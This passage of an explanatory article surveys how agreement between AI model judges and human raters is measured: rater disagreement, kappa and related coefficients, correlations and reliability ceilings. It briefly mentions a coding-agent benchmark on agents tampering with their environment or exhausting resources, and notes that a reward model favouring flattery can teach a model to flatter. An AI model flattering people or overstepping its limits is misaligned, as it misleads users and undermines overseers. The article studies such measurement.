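# Measuring how well AI models agree with human judgement on subjective tasks

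## What is measured, and why people's answers differ

To measure human-AI agreement, researchers ask people and an AI model the same questions and measure how closely the answers match. On a low-subjectivity task, such as judging whether a review mentions a refund, almost all careful people give the same answer. On a subjective task, such as judging whether a summary is good, a comment is toxic or a reply is kind, careful, informed people can give different answers without any of them being mistaken. People now use language models to make many of these subjective judgements.

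Suppose a customer who has had a miserable week tells a shop's chatbot that a birthday present never arrived, and the chatbot apologises and offers a refund. Five people rate how supportive the reply is from 1 to 5, giving it 2, 3, 3, 4 and 5. A model gives it a 3. Whether the model agrees with them depends on how we compare the scores. Its 3 matches two of the five people, and is also both the most common score and the middle one. A model that answered 3.4 would match the average but none of the individual scores. A model that answered 5 would match one person, who may have had good reasons for that score. The people also disagree with each other, since only one of the ten possible pairs gave the same score.

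The reply is an *item*, the people are *raters* (many papers call them annotators or coders), and the five raters together are a *panel*. A language model that does the same job is a *model judge*. Before scoring the judge, a researcher has to pick a *reference*, the human answer to compare it with, which may be one rater's label, a majority vote or an average. In the example, whether a 3 counts as exactly right or slightly off depends only on that choice.

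Gu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge*, describe model judges as language models that evaluate objects, actions or decisions against set rules, criteria or preferences. The judge receives the item and a prompt, and usually returns its verdict in one of three forms:

- a label, as when the prompt asks whether an article supports a given sentence, yes or no;
- a score on a scale, as when the prompt asks for a rating of a summary from 1 (worst) to 5 (best);
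- a choice between two answers, as when the prompt asks which of two summaries is better.

Small choices in the design of a form affect what raters can record. Some choice tasks allow no ties, some allow one kind, and some, as Gu and colleagues note, offer separate ties for "both good" and "both bad". A rater who finds two answers equally poor and has no tie option will pick one anyway, and that pick will look like a preference.

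### Why raters differ

Some disagreement comes from carelessness. For *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026), annotators reconstructed the arguments in political tweets, including enthymemes, which are arguments with a part left unstated. One annotator sometimes produced valid work but, for runs of consecutive tweets, wrote reconstructions that were off-topic or ignored the required structure. These runs point to carelessness, since a considered opinion about politics would hardly come and go in streaks. For *Data Annotation as Measurement*, Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) reviewed 132 publications on the quality of human labelling and interviewed ten researchers who had done such work. The interviewees mostly described honest mistakes caused by tiredness or by shortcuts such as judging a text's sentiment by its keywords.

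Unclear instructions also cause disagreement, however hard raters try. In the tweet project, agreement started at 0.018 on a coefficient where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. It reached 0.454 by the third batch, after the team had revised its guidelines. The team had also narrowed the material to controversial content just before the sharpest rise, so the improvement cannot all be attributed to clearer wording.

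*Different Tastes of Entities* (2024), a study of labelling names in text, gives the example of Edeka, a supermarket chain. When somebody is on the way to Edeka, one annotator may label the name as a place and another as an organisation. In the study's Bavarian data, this mismatch counts as an annotator's error, but in English it would more likely count as a change in the guidelines. Whether one of the labels is a mistake therefore depends on the guidelines in force. Readers of published work often can't check these. In *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026) examined papers that used human raters to evaluate long generated texts and found that only around half included the guidelines.

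Then there are ambiguous items. Imagine a comment under a stranger's photograph that reads "well done, genius". Without the rest of the thread, one rater takes it as praise and another as a jeer, and both have read it competently. No rewording of the instructions will help, because the missing information is missing from the item. (Harvey and colleagues call this "impossibility" and keep "ambiguity" for faulty instructions; other authors commonly use "ambiguity" for the text itself.)

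Raters who understand both the task and the item may still hold it to different standards. Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, gathered ratings of 200 conversations in which one person shares a problem and another offers support. One supporter wrote a line beginning "Yea, we all wish things were different". Of four crowd workers, one marked it as validating the other person's emotions, a second as encouraging them to say more, a third as showing understanding, and the fourth as dismissing their emotions. Experts in communication called it dismissive, because it treats one person's trouble as everybody's. The researchers suspect that lay raters give a speaker credit for meaning well, while experts judge the words themselves. Both standards are reasonable, though the researchers also allow that the crowd workers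 may simply have made less effort.

How much room there is for taste depends on the exact question. In one of the sets of conversations that Kumar and colleagues used, the experts agreed fairly well on whether a supporter had encouraged the other person to elaborate, with a median coefficient of 0.69. They agreed less on whether the supporter had shown understanding by paraphrasing, with a median of 0.43. Experts have to infer understanding, whereas they can easily see a question mark at the end of a sentence.

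Other authors divide the causes differently. In 2015, Aroyo and Welty proposed a scheme with three sources: the text, the guidelines and the annotator. *From Disagreement to Understanding* (2025) builds on that scheme. *A Taxonomy of Rater Disagreements* (2023), on toxic comments, allows for true randomness. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) adds a distinction between systematic and random variation. This matters for modelling because a model can learn that a group of raters consistently reads a phrase as an insult, but it cannot learn to predict accidental clicks.

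Carelessness is the only cause above that is plainly an error by the rater. Treating every odd answer as an error can leave annotators unpaid. Harvey and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Zhang and colleagues in which managers responded to low agreement by rejecting the work of large numbers of annotators and not paying them for it, when disagreement on that scale more likely pointed to a fault in the task. In *ToxiREX* (2026), a dataset of toxic comments, annotators first chose exactly the same answers on between 34% and 82% of comments, depending on the question. They then reviewed their differences, corrected errors, and marked the cases where they accepted that the other answers were equally correct. With those cases counted as agreement, the figure was at least 72% on every question, though people may be more generous about a colleague's answer in hindsight than they were when they gave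 their own. Most of the remaining disagreement was subjective, usually because the annotators had read the comment differently, which shows how hard it can be to separate an ambiguous item from a difference in outlook.

### Raters who disagree with themselves

People sometimes change their answers when they label the same item twice. In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023) had crowd workers label 50 items from each of four tasks, including spotting offensive language and judging sentiment, then label the same items again two weeks later. The 16 people who finished both rounds repeated their earlier answer 74.2% of the time, while two different people matched 66.7% of the time. The researchers had picked items on which earlier raters disagreed, so both figures would probably be higher on ordinary material. Still, they are close enough to suggest that much of the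 disagreement between people is the same inconsistency found within one person. Hidden repeats gave similar results in *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), where two annotators labelled material from research papers with "annoying" among the available labels. One annotator kept the original label on 61 of 80 repeats, and the other on 67.

Abercrombie and colleagues hoped that such repeats would help to separate the causes of disagreement. A rater who differs from others but gives the same answer two weeks later presumably has their own standard, while one who changes their answer is more likely to be facing an unclear item or not paying attention. The idea is sensible, but their experiment did not support it. Two researchers labelled the items as subjective, ambiguous or straightforward, and the labels did not explain the pattern of agreement. On one task, the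 two researchers agreed with each other hardly more than chance would produce. The experiment was small, but it is a reason to be wary of inferring the cause of disagreement from its rate. Repeats are also rare. Abercrombie and colleagues found 56 papers reporting them among more than 80,000 in the main archive of language-technology research, though many of those papers had no need of them. Without repeats, a researcher cannot easily tell how much of the disagreement is noise. Disagreement of every kind limits the score that even a perfect model could be expected to get, and this limit is known as the ceiling.

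### What the scores are used for

Agreement scores are usually used to decide whether a model can take over the rating, with few or no people involved. The most visible job is grading other models. In *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026) analysed 3,334 papers on text generation from four conferences. Fewer than 1% of the papers from before 2023 used model judges. Among the 2025 papers, 46% used model judges and 43% used human evaluation. Of the 679 papers that used a model judge across the whole period, only 254 compared it with human judgements. A smaller survey, *A Tale of Two Error Categories* (2026), covers papers on methods for estimating how uncertain a model is. Of the 61 that used an automated judge, 14 had validated it against people.

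Medical researchers have quickly taken up using LLMs as judges. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) counts 7 studies from 2024, 81 from 2025 and 46 from the first two months of 2026. Conference papers are a poor guide to commercial practice, though. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) surveyed practitioners who had deployed AI agents in 26 fields and found that 74% of the agents depended primarily on human evaluation.

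Models also label data for research, such as coding thousands of posts, which a social scientist might once have paid students to do. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) reviews 93 papers on this use. A large fraction recommended it without rigorous validation, and only eight argued against it. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey of model judges working outside English, points out that a bad grader distorts the conclusions about some other system. The risk with a bad labeller is slightly different, because the errors distort a social scientist's findings about people.

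The remaining job of a model judge is to help train other models, and Gu and colleagues list reward models among its roles. A reward model scores another model's outputs during training, which pushes that model towards outputs that score well. If the judge scores flattering outputs too highly, the trained model may well learn to flatter.

### Agreement, correctness and validity

A high score shows that the model answers as the panel does, but not that the panel is right. On a subjective task, there may be no correct answer beyond people's judgements. On tasks that do have a correct answer, a model can match people's preferences and still fail to find it. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 model judges on several benchmarks, including MT-Bench, which records which of two chatbot answers human experts preferred, and JudgeBench, which records which answer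 is objectively correct. Llama 3.3 70B, a model that Meta released in 2024, matched the human preference on 84% of MT-Bench comparisons, leaving out ties, one point behind the best judge. On JudgeBench it matched the correct label 66% of the time, against 96% for the best judge on that benchmark. The two benchmarks contain different questions, so the drop has more than one cause, but the MT-Bench results alone would not have predicted it.

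Measurement theory distinguishes reliability from validity. *Reliability* is the share of the variation in ratings that would reappear if a similar panel rated the same items again. *Validity* is whether the ratings capture the quality the researcher wants to measure. Raters can agree closely and still be "systematically misinterpreting the concept", as Harvey and colleagues put it. For example, if everyone on a panel mistakes length for thoroughness, their thoroughness scores will be consistent but won't measure thoroughness.

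Model judges are a clearer example, because they can repeat their verdicts almost perfectly and still be biased. Norman and colleagues showed each judge the same pairs of answers in both orders. A judge with no position bias should pick the first answer half the time. Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash were off by 19 and 12.5 percentage points. Both scored above 0.95 for giving the same verdicts on a repeat run, so repeating the run would not have revealed the bias. Claude Opus 4.6, a stronger model, was off by less than half a point, which shows that the bias is avoidable.

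Researchers sometimes knowingly make a measure more reliable but less valid. One of Harvey and colleagues' interviewees had worked on a team that coded trial transcripts for gender stereotypes. Because lawyers and witnesses interrupt one another, the coders struggled to decide whether an exchange contained one reference to a woman's sexual behaviour or three. To raise agreement, the team switched to longer stretches of text and coded each one once. They could then no longer count repetitions, although the interviewee said that a listener who hears such a remark five times takes more from it than one who hears it once.

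## The agreement statistics and what each one hides

The simplest statistic is percent agreement, the share of items to which the model and the person give the same label. It is hard to interpret on its own, because two raters who label at random will also match some of the time. They would match on about half of the items with two equally likely labels, and on about a third with three. Chance agreement is higher when some labels are more common than others. Artstein and Poesio (2008), in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, describe a set of utterances in which 95% are statements and 5% are requests for information. Two raters who assigned labels at random in those proportions would match on 90.5% of the utterances (0.95² + 0.05²), so two real raters who matched on 90% would be doing slightly worse than chance.

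### Correcting for chance

Most other statistics for labels take away the agreement that chance would produce. Scott's pi, Cohen's kappa and Fleiss's kappa share one formula:

(A − E) / (1 − E)

Here A is the observed agreement and E is the agreement expected by chance. The numerator is the agreement the raters reached beyond chance, and the denominator is the most they could have reached. A result of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no better than chance, and a negative number means worse than chance. The coefficients differ mainly in how they calculate E.

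- Scott's pi (1955) pools both raters' labels. If a label makes up a share p of the pool, E is the sum of p² over all the labels.
- Cohen's kappa (1960) keeps the two raters apart. If one rater gives a label to a share p of the items and the other gives it to a share q, E is the sum of p × q.
- Fleiss's kappa (1971) works for larger panels. A becomes the share of pairs of raters who match, averaged over the items, and E comes from the pooled labels of the whole panel.

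A is 0.1 for the chatbot's reply about the missing birthday present, because one in ten pairs of raters agreed on it. Despite its name, Fleiss's kappa extends Scott's pi, not Cohen's kappa. Artstein and Poesio attribute the name to historical accident.

Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the observed disagreement divided by the disagreement expected by chance. *RedactionBench* (2026), a benchmark on removing sensitive text from documents, gives the version for yes/no labels. If y of an item's m raters say yes and z say no, the item contributes 2yz / (m − 1). The observed disagreement is the sum of these contributions divided by n, the total number of labels. The expected disagreement is 2YZ / (n(n − 1)), where Y and Z are the total counts of yes and no. Because m can vary from item to item, alpha can be used even when some raters skipped some items.

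Alpha also works for scores. The researcher replaces "same or different" with a distance between answers, usually the squared difference, which makes alpha equal to 1 minus the ratio of the variance within items to the total variance. In *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to choosing among these statistics, James (2026) writes that alpha equals Cohen's kappa for two raters and unordered labels, but Artstein and Poesio's derivation shows that it equals Scott's pi, apart from a small correction for sample size.

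### The same agreement with three different kappas

Suppose a person and a model each label 100 comments as acceptable or unacceptable, and they agree on 90 of them. The table shows three ways this can happen.

| | Both yes | Both no | Only the model says yes | Only the person says yes | Chance agreement | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels split evenly | 45 | 45 | 5 | 5 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
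| Both say yes 90% of the time | 85 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0.82 | 0.44 |
| Model says yes to everything | 90 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0.90 | 0 |

In the second row, chance agreement is 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, so the raters could exceed chance by at most 0.18, and they exceeded it by 0.08. In the last row, a program that always answered "yes" would do as well as the model, so kappa is rightly 0. Scott's pi for that row is slightly negative, at −0.05, because pooling the labels raises chance agreement to 0.905.

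The kappa in the second row also depends on very few comments. If the two raters had both said no to two of the ten comments they disagreed on, it would have been 0.59. A confidence interval would show how uncertain the kappa is. Artstein and Poesio consider such an interval much more useful than a test of whether agreement beats chance, because merely beating chance is not good enough.

### Rare labels and comparisons between datasets

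Real data often resemble the lower rows of the table. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), which tests whether coding agents overstep their limits, compared model judges with people on four kinds of violation. Gemini 3 Flash had a kappa of 0.85 on the label for reading files, 0.37 on following instructions, −0.01 on tampering with the computing environment, and −0.02 on exhausting resources. The average, 0.30, is not representative of any of the four. Environment tampering and resource exhaustion were rare, so chance agreement was close to 1 and a few disagreements took kappa below zero.

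Norman and colleagues describe an extreme case. RewardBench consists of pairs of answers, one better than the other, and its standard loader always puts the better answer first. The reference label is therefore "first" on every item, so observed agreement and chance agreement both equal the judge's share of "first" verdicts, and kappa is 0 however good the judge is. With the order shuffled, the judges' kappas were between 0.62 and 0.90.

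This dependence on label frequencies, called the prevalence problem, makes kappas from different datasets hard to compare. Two raters who each have a 95% chance of labelling an item correctly, whichever label is right, and whose errors are independent will agree on 90.5% of the items in any yes/no dataset. Their kappa is 0.81 if the right answer is yes for half of the items, 0.61 if it is yes for 90%, and 0.14 if it is yes for 99%. Kappa also depends on the number of labels. If the raters are instead right 85% of the time, their kappa is 0.49 with two equally common labels and about 0.69 with ten, assuming their errors spread evenly over the wrong labels.

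So a model with a kappa of 0.6 on toxicity and 0.7 on sentiment may not be better at sentiment. For the same reason, the average kappa of 0.76 that *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* gives for ten medical studies is hard to interpret. One of those studies had 80% raw agreement and a kappa of 0.59. *The Kappa Coefficient and the Prevalence of a Diagnosis* (2018) recommends always reporting the original results with kappa. For yes/no labels, this takes only four counts, from which a reader can calculate any of the coefficients.

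A gap between percent agreement and kappa can have causes besides chance agreement. On MT-Bench, Norman and colleagues found percent agreement 34 to 41 points above kappa for all 21 judges. They attribute the gap to chance, but chance agreement is too low to explain it. If the three verdicts (first answer, second answer, tie) were equally common, chance agreement would be a third, and 85% agreement would give a kappa of about 0.78, not the roughly 0.48 they found. More likely, their percent agreement leaves out the comparisons that people called a tie, while their kappa seems to include them.

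### Where "substantial" and "almost perfect" come from

Many papers translate kappa into words using a scale that Landis and Koch published in 1977. Values of 0 or below are poor, values up to 0.20 are slight, up to 0.40 fair, up to 0.60 moderate, up to 0.80 substantial, and anything higher almost perfect. Landis and Koch acknowledged that the cut-offs were arbitrary, as *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* notes. The three rows of the table all have 90% agreement, but their kappas are substantial, moderate and poor on this scale.

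Other fields use different thresholds. Artstein and Poesio report that most computational linguists follow a stricter rule from Krippendorff, under which values above 0.8 are good and values between 0.67 and 0.8 allow tentative conclusions. Krippendorff later called even 0.8 "a pretty low standard". *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* (2025) takes 0.60 as an industry standard for strong agreement and adds that many texts recommend 0.80. A kappa of 0.65 is therefore substantial by one convention and too low for even tentative conclusions by another. Since kappa also changes with the label frequencies, it is best to leave out words like "substantial".

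### The dispute over kappa

Critics object that kappa can be low even when raters rarely disagree. A doctor may want to know how often a colleague would make the same diagnosis, and kappa does not measure that. *Clinicians are right not to like Cohen's κ* recommends specific agreement, which is calculated separately for positive and negative ratings. For "no", it is twice the number of items that both raters labelled "no", divided by the total number of "no" labels from both raters. In the second row of the table, specific agreement is 0.94 for "yes" and 0.50 for "no".

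The statistician Kilem Gwet blames kappa's estimate of chance agreement. In Cohen's formula, this estimate can range from 0 to 1, but Gwet holds that it should never exceed 0.5. Gwet's alternative, AC1, keeps the formula (A − E) / (1 − E) but changes E, the estimate of chance agreement. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* gives the new E as the sum of p(1 − p) over the labels, divided by the number of labels minus one, where p is a label's pooled share. With two labels this is 2p(1 − p), which shrinks as the labels become more uneven. *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1* applies both coefficients to diagnoses of schizoid personality disorder, on which four pairs of raters agreed in 88% to 100% of cases. The lowest kappa was 0.565 and the lowest AC1 was 0.757.

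Artstein and Poesio defend the low values. Reliable raters have to be able to tell the labels apart, and when one label is very common, raters can agree a great deal without doing so. For two raters who use the labels equally often, they show that

kappa = d / (d + e) − e / (1 − d − e)

where d is the share of items that both raters give the rare label and e is half the share on which they disagree. When both are small, the second term nearly vanishes. Kappa is then roughly the share of one rater's rare labels that the other rater also gave. In the second row of the table, this share is 0.50 and kappa is 0.44.

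The AC1 scores for the same table support kappa's defenders. AC1 is 0.88 for the second row and 0.89 for the third, so a model that labels every comment "yes" scores slightly higher than one that found half of the person's "no" comments. This makes the negative kappas in *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* look less like an artefact. For a rare violation, a kappa just below zero means that the judge and the people agreed on almost none of the cases, and a judge that misses those cases is of little use. The critics are still right that kappa doesn't measure how often the model and a person would match. Specific agreement avoids most of this dispute, because the model that always answers "yes" scores 0.95 on "yes" and 0 on "no".

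A smaller dispute concerns raters who use the labels in different proportions. For the same observed agreement, Cohen's kappa is higher when their proportions differ, which some critics see as rewarding disagreement. Artstein and Poesio reply with the example of two stock analysts, an optimist and a pessimist. The two agree less often than like-minded analysts would, so when both say "buy", the advice deserves more confidence. Kappa suits that case. When the question is whether any other rater would have given the same labels, they recommend Scott's pi or alpha, which, unlike kappa, make no allowance for a model being more lenient than the human raters. *Judging the Judges* (2024), which tests model judges on answers to trivia questions, uses Scott's pi alongside percent agreement. The choice often makes little difference. In one of Artstein and Poesio's examples, one coder labels 30% of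 the utterances as statements and the other labels 40%, and pi is 0.341 while kappa is 0.348.

### Statistics for scores

On a scale from 1 to 5, plain kappa treats a 4 against a 5 as just as bad as a 1 against a 5. Weighted kappa, which Cohen introduced in 1968, gives each disagreement a weight and is 1 minus the observed weighted disagreement divided by the expected one. With linear weights, a four-point gap counts four times as much as a one-point gap. With quadratic weights it counts sixteen times as much. The two versions can give quite different values for the same ratings, so a paper needs to state which it used. (The length and wording of the rating scale change the results too.)

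Many papers on model judges use Pearson's correlation instead. For human scores x and model scores y, with averages x̄ and ȳ, it is

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √(Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²)

Pearson correlation subtracts each rater's average and divides by the spread of that rater's scores, so it is unaffected by a constant gap between two raters or a difference in how widely they spread their scores. If a person scores four replies 2, 3, 4 and 5, and a model scores them 1, 2, 3 and 4, the correlation is 1 even though the model is always one point lower.

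| Statistic | Value |
|---|---|
| Exact agreement | 0 |
| Mean absolute error | 1 point |
| Cohen's kappa | −0.23 |
| Kappa with quadratic weights | 0.71 |
| Intraclass correlation, absolute agreement | 0.77 |
| Intraclass correlation, consistency | 1 |
| Pearson's correlation | 1 |
| Rank correlation | 1 |

The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of the total variation in scores that comes from real differences between the items. James lists six versions of it. Some count a constant gap between raters as error (absolute agreement) and others ignore it (consistency), which is why the table has both 0.77 and 1. The versions also differ in whether they describe one rater's scores or the average of several raters' scores, which is more reliable. An ICC of 0.8 is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which version was used.

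These correlations all depend on the mix of items, much as kappa depends on the mix of labels. Adding a few very bad replies that everybody scores 1 will usually raise the correlations, even if the raters agree no better on the other replies.

A correlation does not measure whether a model scores too high or too low on average. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), two small open models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, had correlations of 0.28 and 0.34 with people's average scores. Llama also scored 23 points too high on average, and Qwen almost 10. This bias is easier to correct than a low correlation, because subtracting the average gap would probably remove much of Llama's error but would leave its correlation unchanged.

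In *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025), 54 models judged how well 1,994 answers matched reference answers, and three human experts rated each answer. Thirty-six models reached a correlation of at least 0.80 with the experts' average score. Only 27 of these also passed a second test, which compared the models' kappas with the experts to the experts' kappas with each other. Harsh or lenient scoring may explain some of the nine failures, but the second test also compared the models with individual experts instead of their average.

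### What ties do to rank correlations

Rank correlations use only the order of the scores. Spearman's rho is Pearson's correlation calculated on ranks. Kendall's tau is the share of all item pairs that the two raters put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders.

Both are harder to interpret when many items have the same score. Suppose a person scores 100 summaries from 1 to 5 and gives each score twenty times. Of the 4,950 possible pairs, 950 are ties. A model that gives every summary a different score from 1 to 100 has to put the tied summaries in some order. Even if it never contradicts the person's order, the simplest version of Kendall's tau would be only 0.81. The common version, tau-b, adjusts for ties but would still be only 0.90. If a judge instead gives nearly everything a 4, its rank correlation depends on the few items it scored differently.

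*Beyond Correlation* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2024) notes that researchers disagree about how well rank correlations handle many ties. It adds that people who rate a text from 1 to 5 are not trying to rank it against other texts, so the order of their scores may mean less than the statistic implies.

### Systematic errors

Researchers designed the agreement coefficients for panels of people. Elangovan and colleagues point out that Krippendorff considered alpha a measure of reliability only if the raters work independently from the same instructions, the raters are interchangeable, and nobody knows the correct answers. A model and a person are not interchangeable if the person's labels are the standard for the model.

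They also object that the correction for chance is meant for random errors, which would fall on different items if the raters started again, whereas a model tends to repeat the same error on the same kind of item. Suppose a person labels 50 out of 100 comments as toxic, and a model disagrees on ten of the 100. Kappa is 0.80 if the ten errors are scattered at random, with five in each direction. It is also 0.80 if all ten are harmless comments in one dialect that the model calls toxic, although that model would be a much worse moderator.

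Artstein and Poesio describe simulations by Reidsma and Carletta in which machine-learning systems could learn from very noisy labels as long as the disagreements had no pattern. When the disagreements had a pattern, the systems generalised poorly even from labels with high agreement.

(A − E) / (1 − E) still describes how closely two sets of labels match, whoever or whatever produced them. But it no longer supports the inference usually drawn from a panel of people, that another rater would probably have given much the same labels. Researchers also have to look for systematic errors separately, for example by comparing the disagreements across labels and types of text. Elangovan and colleagues add that the coefficients treat all variation as bad, even though items in a subjective task don't have one right answer.

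### Single items and whole systems

The statistics so far compare answers on single items. Many people instead compare the average scores a model judge gives to several systems, to find out which writes the best summaries. Averaging removes most of the random error. If a judge's errors on single summaries are independent and have a standard deviation of one point, the error on an average of 400 summaries has a standard deviation of only 0.05. A judge can therefore agree poorly with people on single summaries and still rank the systems correctly. Constant leniency doesn't change the ranking either, since it raises every system's average by the same amount.

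A judge can agree with people on most items and still rank systems wrongly, because errors that favour one system do not average out. Suppose people score the same number of summaries from two systems, giving X an average of 3.6 and Y an average of 3.5. A judge gives the human score to every summary from X and to 80% of those from Y, but scores the other 20% one point too high, perhaps because they are longer. It matches people on 90% of the items but ranks Y first, with an average of 3.7. Rankings of systems also rest on few data points, so a judge can match the human ranking by chance. With only three systems, a random order is correct one time in six.

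### Choosing a statistic

*BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of legal reasoning in German law, combines these statistics well. It reports Pearson and Spearman correlations with the average human grade because people will use the benchmark to rank systems. It adds mean absolute error because a strict judge's grades can correlate well with human grades but be much lower. It also reports Cohen's kappa on pass or fail, since a high correlation does not guarantee agreement at the pass mark, and uses intraclass correlations to measure how reliable the reviewers' own grades are. For labels, *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports percent agreement alongside alpha and kappa, because in some settings nearly every label is "no".

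The table below covers the common questions. Comparing the spread of a panel's answers with the spread of a model's requires different measures that work on whole distributions.

| Question | Statistic | What to report with it |
|---|---|---|
| How often would the model and a person give different labels? | Percent agreement | The counts for each combination of labels |
| Can the model tell the labels apart, including rare ones? | Cohen's kappa | Specific agreement for each label |
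| Would another person have given the same labels? | Scott's pi, Fleiss's kappa or Krippendorff's alpha, among people | A confidence interval |
| Are the model's scores close to people's? | Mean absolute error, weighted kappa or the intraclass correlation for absolute agreement | The average gap, with its direction |
| Does the model put items in the same order as people? | Spearman's rho or Kendall's tau | The share of ties |
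| Does the model rank systems as people do? | Rank correlation between the systems' average scores | The number of systems |

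## How disagreement among raters limits a model's score

Even a model that predicted people's average ratings as well as possible would not reach a correlation of 1 with them. If two groups of five people rate the same chatbot reply, their averages will usually differ, and a model given only the reply cannot predict which group a researcher recruited. The highest correlation a model can be expected to reach, called the ceiling, depends on how much the raters disagree, how many of them rate each item, and how much the items differ from one another.

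### Deriving the ceiling

Suppose each item has a shared score, T, which is the average it would get from an unlimited number of similar raters. One rater's score, X, is the shared score plus that rater's deviation from it:

X = T + e

Uto (2026), in *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?*, treats T as the expected score across a population of raters, so T need not be a correct answer. On a subjective task, e can therefore include considered differences in taste as well as lapses in attention. Statisticians call all of e noise, but only because it varies from rater to rater.

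Now average the scores of k raters and call the result Y. If the deviations average out to zero on every item, and one rater's deviations are unrelated to another's, averaging divides their variance by k:

Var(Y) = Var(T) + Var(e) / k

The reliability of the average, ρₖ, is the share of this variance that comes from T:

ρₖ = Var(T) / (Var(T) + Var(e) / k)

A perfect predictor gives each item its shared score. Because the deviations are unrelated to T, the covariance of T and Y is simply Var(T), so the correlation between them is

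Var(T) / √(Var(T) × Var(Y)) = √(Var(T) / Var(Y)) = √ρₖ

The ceiling is therefore the square root of the reliability. If a panel's average rating has a reliability of 0.64, a perfect predictor would correlate with it at 0.8.

The Spearman-Brown formula, which dates from 1910, gives the reliability of k raters from the reliability of one:

ρₖ = kρ₁ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ₁)

Averaging the ratings of several unreliable raters can produce a fairly reliable score. In three sets of ratings in *SCRIBE* (2026), a single rater had a reliability of 0.245 to 0.400, while the average of eight raters had a reliability of 0.72 to 0.84. Each extra rater improves reliability by less than the one before.

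### One population worked through

If the shared scores have a variance of 1 and the raters' deviations have a variance of 2, one rater's reliability is 1/3, and the average of five raters has a reliability of 1 / (1 + 2/5), or 0.71. The correlation between any two sets of scores is the square root of the product of their reliabilities, and a perfect predictor has a reliability of 1.

| Correlation between | Calculation | Value | Question |
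|---|---|---|---|
| Two single raters | ρ₁ | 0.33 | How closely do two people's scores match? |
| One rater and the average of five others | √(ρ₁ × ρ₅) | 0.49 | How well does a typical person match a panel? |
| A perfect predictor and one rater | √ρ₁ | 0.58 | What is the most a model could expect against one person's scores? |
| Two separate panels of five | ρ₅ | 0.71 | Would a new panel give similar averages? |
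| A perfect predictor and a panel of five | √ρ₅ | 0.85 | What is the most a model could expect against the panel's average? |

All five numbers describe the same people and items. The same perfect predictor would score 0.58 against one rater and 0.85 against five. A model can exceed the 0.33 agreement between two people, although researchers often treat that figure as an upper bound. A model that scored 0.60 against the panel of five would match the panel better than a typical person does, but would still be well below the 0.85 ceiling.

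The gap between a typical person and the ceiling widens as the panel grows. *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (Uehara, 2026) used an archive of 140 recorded English conversations, each scored by about 80 trained raters. The speakers were mostly learners. For fluency, the panel's average score had a reliability of 0.979, so a perfect predictor would correlate with it at 0.99. Individual raters correlated with the panel's score at only 0.62 on average. Uehara's scoring system, which combines measurements of speech timing with one rating from a language model, reached 0.818.

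The "single-human ceiling" in Uehara's title is the average rater's score of 0.62, not a limit on what a model can score. The median rater scored higher, at 0.73, presumably because some weak raters pulled the average down, and the system still did better than 81% of the raters. Its score of 0.818 is 132% of the 0.62 "ceiling" but 83% of 0.99.

### Errors, weighted kappa and noisy models

Noise in the ratings also sets a minimum for a model's error. Pieper and Voran (2026), in *Bounds on Agreement between Subjective and Objective Measurements*, derive the same ceiling for ratings of audio and video quality, and show that a perfect predictor's expected mean squared error is Var(e) / k. In the example population with five raters, this error is 0.4. They calculated both limits for 18 tests on a scale from 1 to 5, with an average of 3.5 to 28 votes per recording or image. The ceilings ranged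 from 0.86 to 0.99, and the smallest typical error to expect from a model ranged from 0.12 to 0.51 points.

Uto approximates kappa with quadratic weights as the correlation multiplied by a penalty for differences in average and spread. The penalty disappears when the model matches the panel on both, so the ceiling is again about √ρₖ. Uto tested this on simulated sets of 1,000 essays, where each essay had two noisy marks from 0 to 10. At the highest noise level, the true scores had a weighted kappa of 0.797 with the average mark, and the formula predicted 0.806.

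The derivation assumes that the model gives the same score every time. If its scores vary from run to run, its imperfect reliability lowers the limit further. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026), on judgements of whether images look authentic, sets the limit at the square root of the product of the panel's reliability and the model's. It estimates the model's reliability by training ten copies of each network and correlating their predictions. In the example population, a model reliability of 0.8 would lower the limit on expected agreement with the panel of five from 0.85 to 0.76. Averaging a model judge's scores over several runs would recover part of the difference.

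### Estimating the ceiling from real ratings

Researchers never observe T, so they have to estimate the reliability from the ratings. One way is to split the panel in two and see how well the halves agree. For *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing*, Parkinson, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked people how safe they would feel in the places shown in 494 street photographs. They split each photograph's raters at random 2,000 times, and the halves' averages correlated at 0.356 on average. Since each half contains only half of the raters, they applied the Spearman-Brown formula with k = 2:

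2 × 0.356 / (1 + 0.356) = 0.525

The square root of the paper's reliability figure, 0.525, is 0.72, though the paper gives the ceiling as 0.737. The researchers' model, which predicts perceived safety from written descriptions of the photographs, reached 0.262.

Splitting is harder to interpret when some items have many more ratings than others. In this study, 16 photographs had about 64 ratings each, while the median photograph had five. Raters may also agree closely on some items and hardly at all on others, but the usual formulas assume the same amount of noise for every item.

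Cumlin (2026), in *RHO-PERFECT*, offers an estimator for such uneven panels, called rho-Perfect. It has three steps:

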